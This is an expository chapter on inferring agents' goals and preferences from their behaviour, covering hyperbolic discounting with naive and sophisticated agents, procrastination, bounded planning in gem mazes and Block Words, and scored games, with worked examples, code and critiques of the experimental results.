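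By the end of the full animations, people and the planning model favoured the same goal in 23 of the 24 scenarios, though they sometimes disagreed earlier. In one clip, Large came up behind Small, pushed it one step towards the flower and went off to the tree. People saw this as help, but the model didn't infer a helping goal because Small was so close to the flower that the push was unnecessary. Ullman and colleagues mention a related limit. Their helper acts only if Small has some chance of success, while people often help with goals they think are hopeless. They suggest that a helper's utility might also have to depend on Small's value function, which measures how good Small's prospects are from its current position.

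The four options left out at least one other goal. Large might want Small to be on the flower regardless of what Small wants, much as an agent might want to be in the Italian restaurant regardless of what it serves. As long as Small wanted the flower, this Large would clear the same paths and give the same pushes as a helper. If Small changed its mind and set off for the tree, a helper would let it go, but this Large would still want it on the flower.

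## A walk past the donut shop: preferences and temptation

Zoe had to predict Ali's choice of bar. Anyone with a plan has a similar problem, because carrying it out depends on her own later choices, which she may predict wrongly. Evans and colleagues explore this with an imagined small town that has a vegetarian café, a noodle shop and two branches of a donut chain. Alice sets out for the café by the shortest route, which takes her past one of the donut shops, and she stops there and eats a donut instead.

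The student with the food trucks also changed direction partway, but he had just seen something new behind the building, whereas Alice knew about the donut shop before she left. The textbook discusses the same difference with Fred, a smoker who knows the health effects and keeps trying to quit. When Fred lights a cigarette, his craving has changed what he wants. It hasn't changed his belief about whether smoking is worth it, because changing a belief by Bayes' rule requires an observation, and a craving isn't evidence about the world.

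### Preferences that reverse with distance

Hyperbolic discounting is a common model of such changes. It multiplies the utility of an outcome by

1 / (1 + kd)

where d is the delay before the outcome and k sets how steeply its value falls. If k is 1 and we count in days, $100 now is better than $110 tomorrow, which counts as only $55. If both sums are a month further away, the $100 counts as 100/31 = 3.23 and the $110 as 110/32 = 3.44, so the same person would rather wait for the larger sum. When the 30th day comes, she changes her mind and takes the $100.

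Exponential discounting doesn't have this effect. It multiplies a reward's value by the same factor for each day of delay, so two rewards a day apart always compare in the same way. Evans and colleagues note in their slides that any other form of discounting leads to inconsistency over time.

Suppose a donut is worth 4 to Alice and dinner at the café is worth 10, k is 1, and she makes few random errors. The donut shop is three steps from her starting point and the café is five.

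| Where Alice is | Value of the donut | Value of the café |
|---|---|---|
| At the start | 4/4 = 1 | 10/6 = 1.67 |
| One step before the donut shop | 4/2 = 2 | 10/4 = 2.5 |
| Beside the donut shop | 4 | 10/3 = 3.33 |

She prefers the café until the last moment. Her utilities of 4 and 10 stay the same throughout, and only the delays change.

### Predicting one's own choices

The discount alone doesn't determine Alice's route, which also depends on what she expects to do beside the shop. With discounting, the expected utility of an action becomes

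EU_s,d[a] = U(s, a) / (1 + kd) + E[EU_s',d+1[a']]

where a' is the agent's prediction of her next action. Evans and colleagues define two types of agent, which differ in a single line of code:

```
var EU = function(state, option, delay) {
  var now = utility(state, option) / (1 + k * delay);
  return isLast(state) ? now : now + expectation(Infer({ model() {
    var next = transition(state, option);
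    var later = sample(act(next, delay + 1));  // naive
    // var later = sample(act(next, 0));       // sophisticated
    return EU(next, later, delay + 1);
  }}));
};
```

A naive agent predicts her later choices using delays measured from now. Alice is naive, so when she imagines standing beside the donut shop, she still compares 1 with 1.67 and expects to walk on. A sophisticated agent resets the delay to 0 when she predicts a later choice, because the delay will be 0 when she makes that choice. Beth has the same utilities and the same k as Alice but is sophisticated, so she compares 4 with 3.33 and expects to give in.

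Beth therefore knows that the short route leads to a donut, which is worth 1 to her at the start. She takes a longer route that reaches the café after seven steps without passing the shop, because it is worth 10/8 = 1.25. Alice takes the short route because she expects to reach the café that way, which would be worth 1.67.

Beth doesn't always avoid the shop. If the café were worth 13, it would still be worth 4.33 from beside the shop, so she would know she could resist and would take the short route. If the long route were closed and the café were worth 10, she would be unable to get herself there and would set out for a donut instead. An observer couldn't then tell her actions from those of someone who simply prefers donuts.

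The distinction between the two types comes from the economists O'Donoghue and Rabin. *Naive QH Discounting* (2024), a set of lecture slides, summarises their 1999 work. Acland (2022) describes another type of agent, who knows that her later selves will be biased towards the present but believes that they will be naive about it. On this walk she would behave like Beth, because the only later choice that matters is the one beside the shop. *Partial Identifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning For Agents With Non-Exponential Discounting* (2024) adds a resolute agent, who keeps to the preferences she had at the start. She would walk past the donuts and eat at the café, like someone who doesn't discount at all. The paper also proves that under exponential discounting, naive, sophisticated and resolute agents all behave optimally, so their behaviour doesn't distinguish them.

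With hyperbolic discounting, changing the available options can show whether a person is naive or sophisticated. Freeman (2016), in *Revealing Sophistication and Naïveté from Procrastination*, shows that an extra opportunity to complete a task can make a naive person finish later and a sophisticated person finish earlier. Suppose an essay takes a student 2.5 units of effort on Monday, when the library is quiet, or 6 on Wednesday, and that k is 1. On Monday, the student discounts Wednesday's effort to 6/3 = 2, so both types wait until Wednesday.

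Now suppose the teacher also accepts essays on Thursday, when writing one takes 11 units of effort. On Wednesday, Thursday's effort counts as 5.5, which is less than the 6 needed that day, so a student who has waited until then will wait again. The naive student doesn't foresee this and finishes on Thursday. The sophisticated student foresees it, so on Monday she compares 2.5 now with 11/4 = 2.75 on Thursday and writes the essay that day, two days earlier than without the extension.

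### Utilities that fit the walk

The observer sees only the walk and has to work back to the utilities. If the donut is worth 4 and k is 1, Alice sets out for the café only if its utility is above 6, because U/6 must be greater than 1. She gives in only if its utility is below 12, because U/3 must be less than 4. The same calculation for other values of k, and for Beth's long route, gives these ranges for the utility of the café:

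| Walk | k = 0.5 | k = 1 | k = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sets out for the café, then gives in (naive) | 5.6 to 8 | 6 to 12 | 6.3 to 20 |
| Takes the long route to the café (sophisticated) | 7.2 to 8 | 8 to 12 | 8.6 to 20 |

If Alice did set out for the café and give in, the café must be worth more to her than a donut, whatever the value of k. How much more is unclear, because the upper limit rises with k. An observer who doesn't know k can't tell a mild preference with mild discounting from a strong preference with steep discounting. Beth's detour narrows the range of k a little, because it makes sense only if k is above 1/3. With less discounting, she could have resisted the donut whenever the café was worth the long walk.

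These ranges assume that Alice was heading for the café, but with a single donut shop, her path would look the same if she had wanted a donut all along. This is why the map has a second branch slightly closer to the start, where anyone who just wanted a donut would have gone. If that branch is two steps away, its donut is worth 4/3 = 1.33 to Alice at the start, so with k at 1 the café must be worth at least 8 for her to walk past the branch. For Beth, the range shrinks to between 10.7 and 12. If the café were worth 10 to her, she would go to the nearer branch.

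Evans and colleagues' model also splits each restaurant's utility into a part the agent receives on arrival and a part that comes a step later, so it can represent food that is pleasant to eat and unpleasant afterwards. Suppose the donut gives 6 on arrival and −2 a step later, while the café's whole benefit comes a step after arrival. The donut's total is still 4, but beside the shop it is now worth 6 − 2/2 = 5. With one donut shop and k at 1, Alice would set out for the café and give in to the donut if the café's utility was between 7.7 and 20, compared with 6 and 12 before. Giving the program more ways to describe what makes donuts tempting therefore makes it harder to infer from her walk how much she values the café.

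### Temptation, noise and mistaken beliefs

Evans and colleagues infer an agent's utilities jointly with her beliefs, α, k and her type (naive, sophisticated or not discounting at all). When the observer knows that Alice's beliefs are accurate and that the two donut shops are identical, the two main explanations for her walk in the posterior are that she is naive and that her choices are very noisy. To compare them, suppose the observer sees only her last choice, between entering the donut shop and walking on, and starts with four equally likely explanations, in all of which the donut is worth 4.

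| Explanation | P(enters the shop) | Posterior | Posterior after two early orders |
|---|---|---|---|
| Naive, café worth 10, k = 1, α = 1 | 0.66 | 41% | 60% |
| No discounting, café worth 10, α = 1 | 0.002 | 0.2% | 0.5% |
| No discounting, café worth 10, α = 0.2 | 0.23 | 14% | 28% |
| No discounting, café worth 3, α = 1 | 0.73 | 45% | 11% |

At first, the most likely explanation is that Alice prefers donuts. The last column adds two earlier evenings on which she had to order in advance, three steps from a donut and five from the café, and chose the café both times. These orders make temptation the most likely explanation, although noise remains a serious alternative. They would be stronger evidence for temptation if discounting didn't also make distant choices noisier. At that distance, discounting shrinks the gap in value between the two meals to 0.67, so even with α at 1 the naive Alice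 orders from the café only 66% of the time.

What an observer can infer from Beth's walk also depends on her beliefs. If the noodle shop on her long route is closed, she may have been avoiding temptation, or she may have been going for noodles and settled for the café when she found the shop shut. The posterior over her beliefs and utilities therefore links the two. The walk is evidence that she likes noodles if she was confident the shop was open, but it provides no information about how much she likes them if she knew it was closed.

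### Inferences from procrastination and short planning

O'Donoghue and Rabin describe procrastination as putting off unpleasant tasks that we wish we would do sooner. *Learning the Preferences of Bounded Agents*, a 2015 workshop paper by Evans and colleagues, analyses an example in which you can promise to comment on a friend's paper, which is due in eight days. Doing the work lowers your utility by 1, but you then gain R for each remaining day. Each day between promising and doing the work lowers your utility by a tiny amount. A perfect planner either does the work immediately or never promises.

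Suppose R is 0.6 and k is 1. Doing the work the day after promising would cost 1 and bring in 0.6 on each of six days, a net gain of 2.6. But to a naive person who has promised, the work feels like a cost of 1 if he does it today and only 0.5 if he does it tomorrow, while the lost day of benefit feels like 0.3. So he puts it off. He thinks he won't want to put it off again, because the saving from a second day's delay looks like only 0.17 and the loss like 0.2. But the next day he makes the same calculation as before and puts it off again.

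An observer sees the person make the promise and then do nothing for a week. If the observer assumes perfect planning, they have to conclude that the person places little value on helping the friend and is very erratic, because a perfect planner who didn't intend to do the work wouldn't have promised. If the observer allows for discounting, they infer that the person values helping more, though still not much.

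The textbook has a version in which the person waits until the last possible day and then does the work. With two days left, an observer who assumes consistent planning gives a probability of 0.005 that he will do it at the last minute. This observer's prior includes eight possible rewards for finishing, and only the smallest is too small to make the work worthwhile, so after eight days of waiting the smallest reward seems almost certain. An observer who allows for discounting gives a probability of about 0.2. When he does the work, the first observer suddenly has to infer both a large reward and extreme noise, while the second infers a much larger reward than before but hardly changes her estimate of the noise.

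Planning errors other than discounting can also distort inferences about utilities. In another example from the workshop paper, John can climb either a tall peak with a spectacular view and a small risk of disaster, or a short, safe one. Suppose the risk is 1% and a disaster would lower his utility by 1,000. If he plans exactly, he climbs the tall peak only if its view gives him about 10 more units of utility than the short peak's. But if he decides by imagining ten possible climbs, there is a 90% chance that none of them ends in disaster, in which case he will choose the tall peak even if he only slightly prefers its view. An observer who sees him climb it and assumes he plans exactly will conclude that he strongly prefers the view, when he may prefer it only slightly.

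Short-sighted planning has a similar effect. In another of the textbook's examples, someone repeatedly chooses between an option that always gives chocolate and one he hasn't tried. He thinks there is a 30% chance that the untried option always gives champagne, which is worth 20 to him, and that otherwise it always gives nothing. If he plans perfectly for ten choices and still starts with chocolate, chocolate must be worth more than about 16 to him, because trying the other option once would risk only one chocolate for a 30% chance of champagne every time. If he considers only the next choice, chocolate only has to be worth more than 6.

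### How people explained the walks

Evans and colleagues ran three experiments to see whether people reason about temptation in this way. In Experiment 1, 120 participants saw either Alice's walk or Beth's. They knew that the walker had accurate beliefs, and they had already seen two walks suggesting that she preferred the café. They rated four explanations from 1 to 3. Participants rated temptation the best explanation of Alice's walk, ahead of a wish for variety, a preference for donuts and the café being too far away. They rated avoiding temptation the best explanation of Beth's.

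The experiment made temptation an easy answer. The instructions excluded false beliefs, the earlier walks counted against a preference for donuts, and temptation was already on the list of explanations. That list, however, came from a pilot study in which people explained the same walks in their own words.

In Experiment 2, participants saw no earlier walks, the walker's beliefs might be wrong, and participants wrote their own explanations, 31 for Alice's walk and 40 for Beth's. They mentioned false beliefs and plain preferences more often than temptation. Some thought Alice hadn't known about the nearer donut shop, or that she liked the second one better. One participant thought Beth had gone for noodles, found the shop closed and settled for the café.

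The model also ranked temptation below false beliefs and preferences, because temptation works only for a narrow range of utilities. If the café's utility could be anything from 0 to 20, then with k at 1 and the nearer branch open, temptation explains Alice's walk over only a fifth of that range, and Beth's over a fifteenth. Bayes' rule lowers an explanation's score for every setting that predicts a different walk. Evans and colleagues also report that people and the model agreed on the three highest-scoring explanations, but this adds little, since the only other category for people's answers was "other".

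In Experiment 3, 50 participants watched the same person on three walks. She ate donuts twice and went to the café once, by Beth's long route. Participants then judged which she preferred. Counting her choices would favour donuts. A version of the model without time inconsistency also favoured donuts, because it could treat the café visit only as noise. The full model gave a probability of 0.59 that she preferred the café, and 54% of participants judged that she did. Evans and colleagues describe this as a majority agreeing with the model.

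The evidence for a majority is very weak. Evans and colleagues give a 95% confidence interval of ±7 percentage points, or 47% to 61%, which includes an even split. This interval seems too narrow. For 50 independent answers with 54% on one side, the standard error is √(0.54 × 0.46 / 50), or about 7 points, so a simple 95% interval would be about ±14 points. The stated figure looks like one standard error. The participants split 27 to 23, and if two of the 27 had answered differently, the result would have been a tie.

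A match between 54% and 0.59 would also be hard to interpret, because the first is the share of people who gave an answer and the second is a degree of confidence. If every participant had been 59% sure of the café and had picked the more likely option, all 50 would have chosen it. Some of those who chose the café may also have reasoned, without thinking about temptation, that she must have liked it most because she walked furthest for it.

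The result counts against the idea that nearly everyone takes the most frequent choice as the preferred one. If they did, very few participants would have picked the café, but 54% did. However, random guessing would have produced about the same figure.

### Are the undiscounted utilities her real preferences?

When Evans and colleagues' model concludes that Alice prefers the café, it is comparing her undiscounted utilities, 10 and 4. The program stores these in one place and the discount in another, but it didn't have to. Here are two ways of writing what a meal is worth to her at a given delay:

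```
// utilities and discount stored separately
var valueA = function(meal, delay) {
  return utility[meal] / (1 + k * delay);
};

// one table, with an entry for each delay
var valueB = function(meal, delay) {
  return wants[meal][delay];
};
```

Suppose the table lists 4, 2, 1.33, 1 and so on for the donut, and 10, 5, 3.33, 2.5 and so on for the café. The two functions then return the same numbers, so agents using them behave the same way in any town. The second program has no discount and no bias, and its Alice simply wants each meal more the closer it is. When she is beside the shop, she wants the donut most. Because both programs give every walk the same probability, no record of her walks can change the odds between them. The Armstrong–Mindermann result, discussed later, extends this problem to any utility function.

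There is still good reason to give the undiscounted utilities a special place, because they correspond to choices Alice would really make. With k at 1, the café needs a utility of 12 for her to choose it over the donut when she is beside the shop, 6 when she is three steps before it, and about 4.3 when she is thirty steps before it. As the distance grows, the threshold approaches 4, the utility of the donut. Alice would therefore follow her undiscounted ranking if she ordered dinner far enough in advance, whichever way we write the program.

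People also make an effort to protect their long-range plans. Beth walks two extra steps to avoid the donuts, and Fred might throw away his cigarettes. If Fred also regrets each cigarette afterwards, his judgements before and after smoking agree, and only his judgement at the time he smokes differs.

Apparent discounting may also sometimes come from limited foresight. Gabaix and Laibson (2017), in *Myopia and Discounting*, model agents who are perfectly patient but can only estimate the value of future events by noisy simulation. A sensible agent gives a noisy estimate less weight and relies more on her prior. If the noise grows in proportion to the delay, the weight on the estimate is 1/(1 + kd), the same formula as before, where k now measures how quickly the noise grows. Such an agent cares about the undiscounted utilities, and she appears to discount them because her estimates are noisy.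 But we would need evidence that Alice is like this. *Complexity and Hyperbolic Discounting* notes that many studies find people discount money hyperbolically, but that researchers have questioned whether this measures time preferences at all.

The case against starts with people who discount and never change their minds. Suppose Dora has the same utilities as Alice, 4 for the donut and 10 for the café, but discounts exponentially, multiplying by 0.6 for each step. Beside the shop, the café is worth 10 × 0.36 = 3.6 to her, so she prefers the donut. At the start, the donut is worth 0.86 and the café 0.78, and she prefers the donut from any other distance too. Dora never breaks a plan and has nothing to regret. It would be odd to insist that she really prefers the café because her program assigns it a utility of 10. The evidence that Alice really prefers the café comes from her reversal and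 has little to do with the lack of a discount in the utility function.

A reversal doesn't show which preference is right, either. Suppose someone resolves every morning to work through lunch, joins his friends at noon every day and is always glad he did. The same model would fit him well, with work as the distant goal and lunch as the temptation, but his morning resolution is probably the mistake. According to *Procrastination Talk* (2014), present bias and procrastination are biases "(only) relative to" the standard economic model of a fully rational person. The talk also covers paternalistic policies, some of them coercive, that present bias might justify, so calling the earlier preference the real one can have serious consequences for the person at the later moment.

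In another approach to modeling temptation, due to Gul and Pesendorfer and followed by Ahn, Iijima and Sarver (2021), resisting a temptation takes self-control. In a simple version, the effort of walking past the donut shop might lower Beth's utility by 5 even if she succeeds. She would then get 10 − 5 = 5 from the short route, and 10 − 2 = 8 from a detour whose extra walking lowers her utility by 2. She takes the detour although she would have resisted the donut. Her preferences never change in this model, whereas the hyperbolic model explains the same detour by a future change of preference.

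*Reinforcement Learning and Inverse Reinforcement Learning with System 1 and System 2* (Peysakhovich, 2018) instead treats a person as two interacting systems and adapts inverse reinforcement learning to infer the person's "true goals". This is appealing in practice because an assistant could then help the person reach those goals rather than get in the way. However, someone has to decide which system's goals are the true ones before the algorithm can infer them.

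An agent may not even have a single utility function to infer. *Value learning for irrational toy models* describes a toy agent with several preference orderings, which takes an action if at least two of them favour it. Suppose three orderings rank the meals as café, donut, noodles; donut, noodles, café; and noodles, café, donut. Offered two meals at a time, the agent picks the café over donuts, donuts over noodles and noodles over the café. An observer whose program assumes one utility function and a discount would still fit some utilities to these choices and treat whatever they don't explain as error or bias.

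*What are biases anyway* distinguishes preferences inferred from choices, preferences that people state and preferences as internal judgements. Fred's case seems stronger than Alice's because he says that he wants to quit and acts on it, while Alice has said nothing. The participants who thought the walker preferred the café can't provide the missing evidence, since they had only her walks to judge from. Evans and colleagues list finding an alternative to such human judgements as a priority for future work.

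For prediction, an observer can leave the question open by reporting the utilities and k separately. Alice will choose the café if an app asks her in the morning where she wants to eat, but a donut if it asks as she passes the donut shop. The observer can predict both answers, but the app's designer still has to decide when to ask.

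## Keys, doors and blocks: agents that plan only partway

Alice gave in because her preferences changed as she got close to the donut shop. A plan can also fail when the agent's preferences stay the same. Someone who locks himself out while fetching the post wanted to get back in all along, but he didn't think far enough ahead to take his keys. An observer who assumes he planned carefully would have to conclude that he didn't mind being locked out.

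*Online Bayesian Goal Inference for Boundedly-Rational Planning Agents* (Zhi-Xuan, Mann and colleagues, 2020) models agents that search for a plan, stop early, carry out the partial plan and then search again. Its main setting is a maze with three coloured gems, some behind locked doors. Each key can be used only once, so an agent that wastes one may never reach its gem.

### Conditions and search budgets

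The goal in this program is a logical condition on the world, such as "the agent has the blue gem". It is equivalent to a utility function that assigns 1 to every state where the condition is true and 0 to all others. Conditions can be joined, as in "has the red gem and has the blue gem", to describe an agent that wants two things at once, which the earlier maze models couldn't represent. *Causality in the human niche* (2025) gives a similar example of a cook who needs all her ingredients but can get them in any order.

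A condition gives the agent no sense of direction, because every state without the gem has the same utility. An agent that looked only a few steps ahead would usually see nothing to prefer. The planner provides the direction with a heuristic, a quick estimate of how far a state is from the goal. As the agent searches, it picks the next state to explore with probability proportional to

exp(−(c + h) / γ)

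where c is the cost of getting to that state, h is the heuristic's estimate of the remaining distance, and γ sets how random the search is. This is the softmax rule with 1/γ in place of α, but it applies to states the agent imagines, not to actions it takes.

The heuristic can mislead the agent. One version measures the distance through the maze as if every door were open, so the agent finds out that a route needs two keys only if it searches for long enough. The length of each search is random. In the main experiments, the agent draws whether to continue after each state, with probability 0.95 of continuing, and the search ends on the second draw to stop. The average search covers 38 states, but about 12% cover ten or fewer. When the search ends, the agent heads for the last state it selected.

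```
var hasBlueGem = function(state) { return state.owner.blueGem === 'agent'; };

var step = function(state, plan, goal) {
  var current = covers(plan, state) ? plan
    : search(state, goal, sample(budget));
  return {action: nextAction(current, state), plan: current};
};
```

`covers` checks whether the existing plan includes an action for the current state. If it does, the agent takes that action. It searches again only when the plan runs out or something unexpected happens.

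### Inferring the plan along with the goal

The observer's algorithm, called Sequential Inverse Plan Search (SIPS), keeps a collection of guesses, each combining a goal with a partial plan for reaching it. When the agent moves, the observer gives less weight to guesses that predicted a different move. She extends a plan only when the agent's actions have run past its end, so she doesn't have to solve the whole maze for every gem in advance.

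Occasionally the algorithm drops the weakest guesses and copies the stronger ones. It may also bring back a goal it has dropped, or replan from around the point where a guess went wrong. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues report that these revisions are necessary for badly failed plans, where the true goal may have looked unlikely a few moves earlier.

Guessing also helps when nobody can calculate how likely a planner is to produce a given path. In *Probabilistic programs for inferring the goals of autonomous agents*, Cusumano-Towner, Radul and colleagues (2017) used a planner that makes thousands of random choices. They treated it as a black box, ran it for different destinations and favoured the destinations whose simulated paths matched the observed one. The planner searches more thoroughly when it is set to start afresh more times and try more small improvements. Its routes vary widely with one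 start and no improvements, but cluster around the shortest route with ten starts and a thousand improvements.

One of their examples resembles the maze with the gap in the wall. A simulated drone flies past the lower of an enclosure's two doorways. If that doorway is open, the drone is probably heading somewhere outside, but if it is closed, a destination inside is fairly plausible.

### A key spent too soon

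In Zhi-Xuan and colleagues' main example of failure, the agent wants the blue gem, which is behind more than one locked door. It picks up a key and walks past the door that leads to the red gem. It then ignores two more keys at the bottom of the maze and turns towards the first door on the way to the blue gem. On move 21 it opens that door, using up its only key, and can go no further.

After the agent picks up the key, all three gems are still plausible goals under SIPS. It rules out the red gem when the agent passes that door, and it identifies the blue gem as the goal at move 19, when the agent turns towards that gem's first door. The agent's failure two moves later doesn't change this inference, because a short search that ignores locked doors would often lead to this mistake.

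The noisy-optimal baseline assumes an agent that knows the best route to every gem and chooses each move by the softmax rule. It still favours the red gem after the blue gem's door opens. From then on its probabilities stay the same, because the agent can no longer reach any gem, so every move is equally useless for all three. Another method compares the agent's path with the shortest plan for each goal and assumes every goal is still within reach. After the failure it gives all three gems equal probability, including the red one the method had already ruled out.

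Zhi-Xuan and colleagues also asked eight people to judge ten paths, six of them inefficient or failed. SIPS correlated at 0.89 with people's average judgements and the baseline at 0.51. This was a striking result in 2020, but it came from a small pilot study, and the baseline's settings may have widened the gap. Its discount of 0.9 per step reduces the value of a gem twenty steps away to 0.12. Even with α at 5, the baseline agent is then only 1.8 times more likely to make the best move than to waste its only key, so most moves give little evidence about the goal. If the moves had differed more in value, the baseline might have done better on ordinary paths. It would probably have done worse on failed ones, because its agent would have been even less likely to waste the key.

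The results are less one-sided for identifying which gem the agent wanted. Three quarters of the way through each path, SIPS ranked the true gem first 74% of the time and the baseline 80%. However, the baseline had used the test paths in advance to choose which states to plan for, and it took about eight times as long per move. SIPS had an advantage too, because many of the paths came from the same planner that it assumes. Its 79% accuracy on paths produced by five people is more impressive, because it had no model of how those people planned.

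All these methods assume the agent wants one of three gems, which leaves out an agent that only wants to get as close to the blue gem as it can. Such an agent could use the key in the same way and would have succeeded. Giving the agent more keys would let the observer see whether it picks up the blue gem when it reaches it.

### How much search to assume

In that example, the other gems gave the agent no good reason to open the door, but often another goal does. Suppose an agent has one key and uses it on the west door. Gem B is in the room behind that door, but the agent could also have reached it by an open passage. Gem A looks close to the west door, but the agent can reach it only through the east door.

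If the agent wants A, it opens the west door with probability 0.02 when it searches fully and 0.4 when it searches only briefly. If it wants B, the probability is 0.5 however long it searches. At first, the observer thinks A and B are equally likely.

If she assumes the agent searches fully, the probability that it wants A falls to 0.02 / (0.02 + 0.5), or about 0.04. If she thinks half of agents search briefly, an agent that wants A makes this mistake with probability 0.21, so the probability that it wants A falls only to 0.21 / (0.21 + 0.5), or about 0.30.

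| Share of agents that search briefly | P(west door given A) | P(A given west door) |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.02 | 0.04 |
| A quarter | 0.115 | 0.19 |
| Half | 0.21 | 0.30 |
| All | 0.40 | 0.44 |

Opening the west door is evidence against A in every row, but the odds on A are twenty times higher in the last row than in the first. The observer also has to infer the goal and the amount of search together, as with the student's desire and belief. In the third row, if she later learns that the agent wanted A, she should be 95% sure that it searched briefly.

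The agent's next moves may settle the matter, since an agent that walks straight past gem B probably didn't come for it. The observer could also watch the same agent in a maze with only one gem, where she knows the goal and can measure how far ahead the agent plans. That measurement helps only if the agent plans equally far ahead in both mazes, which is doubtful if it is still learning its task.

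### Slips, bad plans and misspelt words

In *Modeling the Mistakes of Boundedly Rational Agents*, Alanqary and colleagues add two more kinds of mistake. The agent may carry out a step of a good plan wrongly, or temporarily confuse its goal with a similar one.

Someone who leaves home without their keys and turns back after one step seems to have made a slip, but if they turn back only at the bus stop, they seem to have planned badly. A probabilistic program can distinguish the two because it treats each slip as a separate event, while a single bad plan can produce many wrong steps. Suppose each slip has a probability of 0.05, a plan that goes wrong for one step has a probability of 0.01, and a plan that leads to the bus stop without the keys has a probability of 0.1. After one step, a slip is five times as likely as a bad plan. If the bus stop is five steps away, five slips in a row have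 a probability of about 0.0000003, so a bad plan is over 300,000 times as likely.

Alanqary and colleagues tested goal confusion with Block Words, a task in which an agent stacks lettered blocks to spell one of five English words. In one animation, the agent wants to spell "pear" but stacks "paer", then corrects it. People recognised the goal as soon as all four letters were in the tower, but the noisy-optimal model gave a higher probability to a word like "reap", because that word takes fewer moves to reach from "paer".

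"Paer" counts as a mistake here because the observer's list contains only English words. If the agent had stopped there and the list had included "paer", the observer could have explained the tower without assuming a mistake. The agent's later correction is better evidence of a mistake than the odd spelling, although the agent might instead have changed its mind.

The full model correlated at 0.87 with the judgements of 18 people in the gem maze and 0.86 with those of 27 people in Block Words. It was the best model overall in both tasks, but not for every kind of mistake. Models that allowed only for slips did slightly better on slips in the maze, and the noisy-optimal model also did well on short planning mistakes in Block Words. A mistake that takes only one or two moves to undo looks much the same whether it came from a bad plan or a slip.

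In the maze, the best-fitting α for the noisy-optimal model was 0.125, the lowest value that Alanqary and colleagues tried. At that value, the best move is only about 1.13 times as likely as a wasted step. An estimate of α can therefore be low because the model omits a kind of mistake the agent makes, as well as because it omits one of the agent's goals.

People could infer an agent's goal despite a mistake, even when they couldn't describe the mistake. When Alanqary and colleagues asked about the last two animations, participants noticed 81% of the mistakes in the maze and 70% in Block Words, but they correctly identified slips only 20% of the time. They may have judged the goal without working out exactly what had gone wrong.

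Later work changed how the observer gets her model of the world and how much detail she simulates. *The Neuro-Symbolic Inverse Planning Engine (NIPE)* (Ying, Collins and colleagues, 2023) replaced the pictures with written descriptions of a game show in which a contestant collects keys to reach a trophy. A language model translates the text into a planning problem, and inverse planning then infers which trophy the contestant wants. This combination predicted people's judgements better than a language model alone. In all of these studies, the observer still knew in advance which goals were possible.

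### Words that nobody listed

Zhi-Xuan, Kang and colleagues (2024) removed the list of possible goals from Block Words in *Infinite Ends from Finite Samples*. They told participants that the goal was an English word of three to eight letters, and participants typed in their guesses as the tower grew. The blocks in each scenario could spell between 145 and 807 words.

In their model, a statistical model of English spelling suggests complete words from partial ones. If the builder puts "i" on top of "nk", it may suggest "pink". Inverse planning then tests that suggestion against the builder's moves. If the builder next puts "t" on top of the "p" block, "pink" becomes unlikely, because the builder would have to take the "t" off again to spell it. At the noise level that fitted people best, those two extra actions make the move about 7.4 times less likely than putting the "t" down. Spelling alone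 can't rule out "pink", since the tower still ends in "ink" and the "p" is still on the table.

Some words come to mind more easily than others, so the algorithm divides the weight of each new word by the probability of suggesting it. Otherwise a familiar word would gain weight both for being a likely goal and for being easy to think of. The correction works only for words that the algorithm suggests. In one scenario the goal was "chump", and most people didn't think of it until the last step, after guesses like "jump" and "hump". A version of the model that kept only two guesses at a time made the same mistake, while one that checked every word gave "chump" a substantial probability earlier.

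The experiment had 100 participants. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues compared people's guesses with each model's using an overlap score, which is 1 when two sets of guesses match exactly and 0 when they share nothing:

| Method | Overlap with people |
|---|---|
| Suggest words, then test them (two guesses) | 0.35 |
| Check every word | 0.31 |
| Suggest words without testing them | 0.30 |
| Another group of people | 0.44 |

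The models differ only slightly in how well they match people's judgments, and all of them match much less closely than people match each other. The clearest evidence for the testing step comes from scenarios like "pink", where both people and the full model were much more accurate than the method that only completed partial words. The full model fitted best with two guesses, which suggests that people consider very few goals at once.

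The builder in this model also differs from the 2020 agent in that its choice of action is random again. It uses a limited search to estimate how many moves would remain after each action, then chooses among the actions by the softmax rule. A more informed search method matched people's guesses slightly less well than a simpler one. But when the model checked every word, using the informed search and replanning more often raised the average probability of the true word, the builder's goal, from 0.153 to 0.186.

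Even without a list, the goals were words from a dictionary, so someone sorting the blocks alphabetically or building the tallest possible tower would still look like they were spelling a word.

### Goals that keep score

People set themselves stranger goals than these. In *Goals as Reward-Producing Programs*, Davidson, Todd and colleagues (2024) asked participants to explore a simulated child's bedroom full of toys and invent a single-player game. The researchers translated 98 of the games into programs that score a record of someone's play. Each program specifies what earns points, such as a throw that starts on the rug and ends in the bin, and how many. It can also specify how to set up the room and when the game ends.

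A game like this differs from a condition or from a score for a single state. Here are three possible goals for a child with a ball:

```
// a condition to satisfy
var inBin = function(end) { return end.ballPlace === 'bin'; };

// a score for the final state
var closeness = function(end) { return -end.metresFromBin; };

// a program that scores everything that happened
var points = function(history) {
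  return countTimes(history, [thrownFrom('rug'), inFlight, landedIn('bin')]);
};
```

They judge the same afternoon differently:

| What the child does | Condition | Final score | Game |
|---|---|---|---|
| Walks to the bin and drops the ball in | Met | 0 | 0 |
| Throws once from the rug and gets it in | Met | 0 | 1 |
| Throws five times from the rug, gets three in, and the last lands a metre away | Not met | −1 | 3 |

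All misses count the same under the condition, while the final score ranks them by distance. Both depend only on where the ball ends up, so neither distinguishes a throw from a drop. The game distinguishes them by the order of events. The utility functions in earlier sections could represent this only if the state also included what had happened so far. Davidson and colleagues keep this history with an interpreter that goes through the record of play and tracks how much of each throw is complete.

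Scores also determine how to trade one result against another. Suppose a successful throw from the rug earns 1 point and one from the doorway earns 3, but throws from the rug go in 60% of the time and throws from the doorway only 30%. A child who wants the most points should throw from the doorway, which earns 0.9 points on average compared with 0.6 from the rug, while a child who only wants the ball in the bin should throw from the rug. But a child who throws from the rug could also be playing for points in a game where a doorway score is worth less than twice a rug score.

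Davidson and colleagues note that any condition can be turned into a score by giving a point for satisfying it. *Highly Incremental* (2026) does something similar in a programming language, where a `reward` statement at the end of a program generalises a statement that some condition must hold there. Turning a scored game into a condition is harder, because a condition such as "score at least three" doesn't distinguish three points from ten.

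The 98 games don't show that most human goals have this form, because Davidson and colleagues required every game to have a scoring system and left out several that were unclear or too complex to model. They also learned the goals from participants' descriptions, whereas an observer who saw a child throw one ball into the bin would have to choose among countless programs that give that throw a point.

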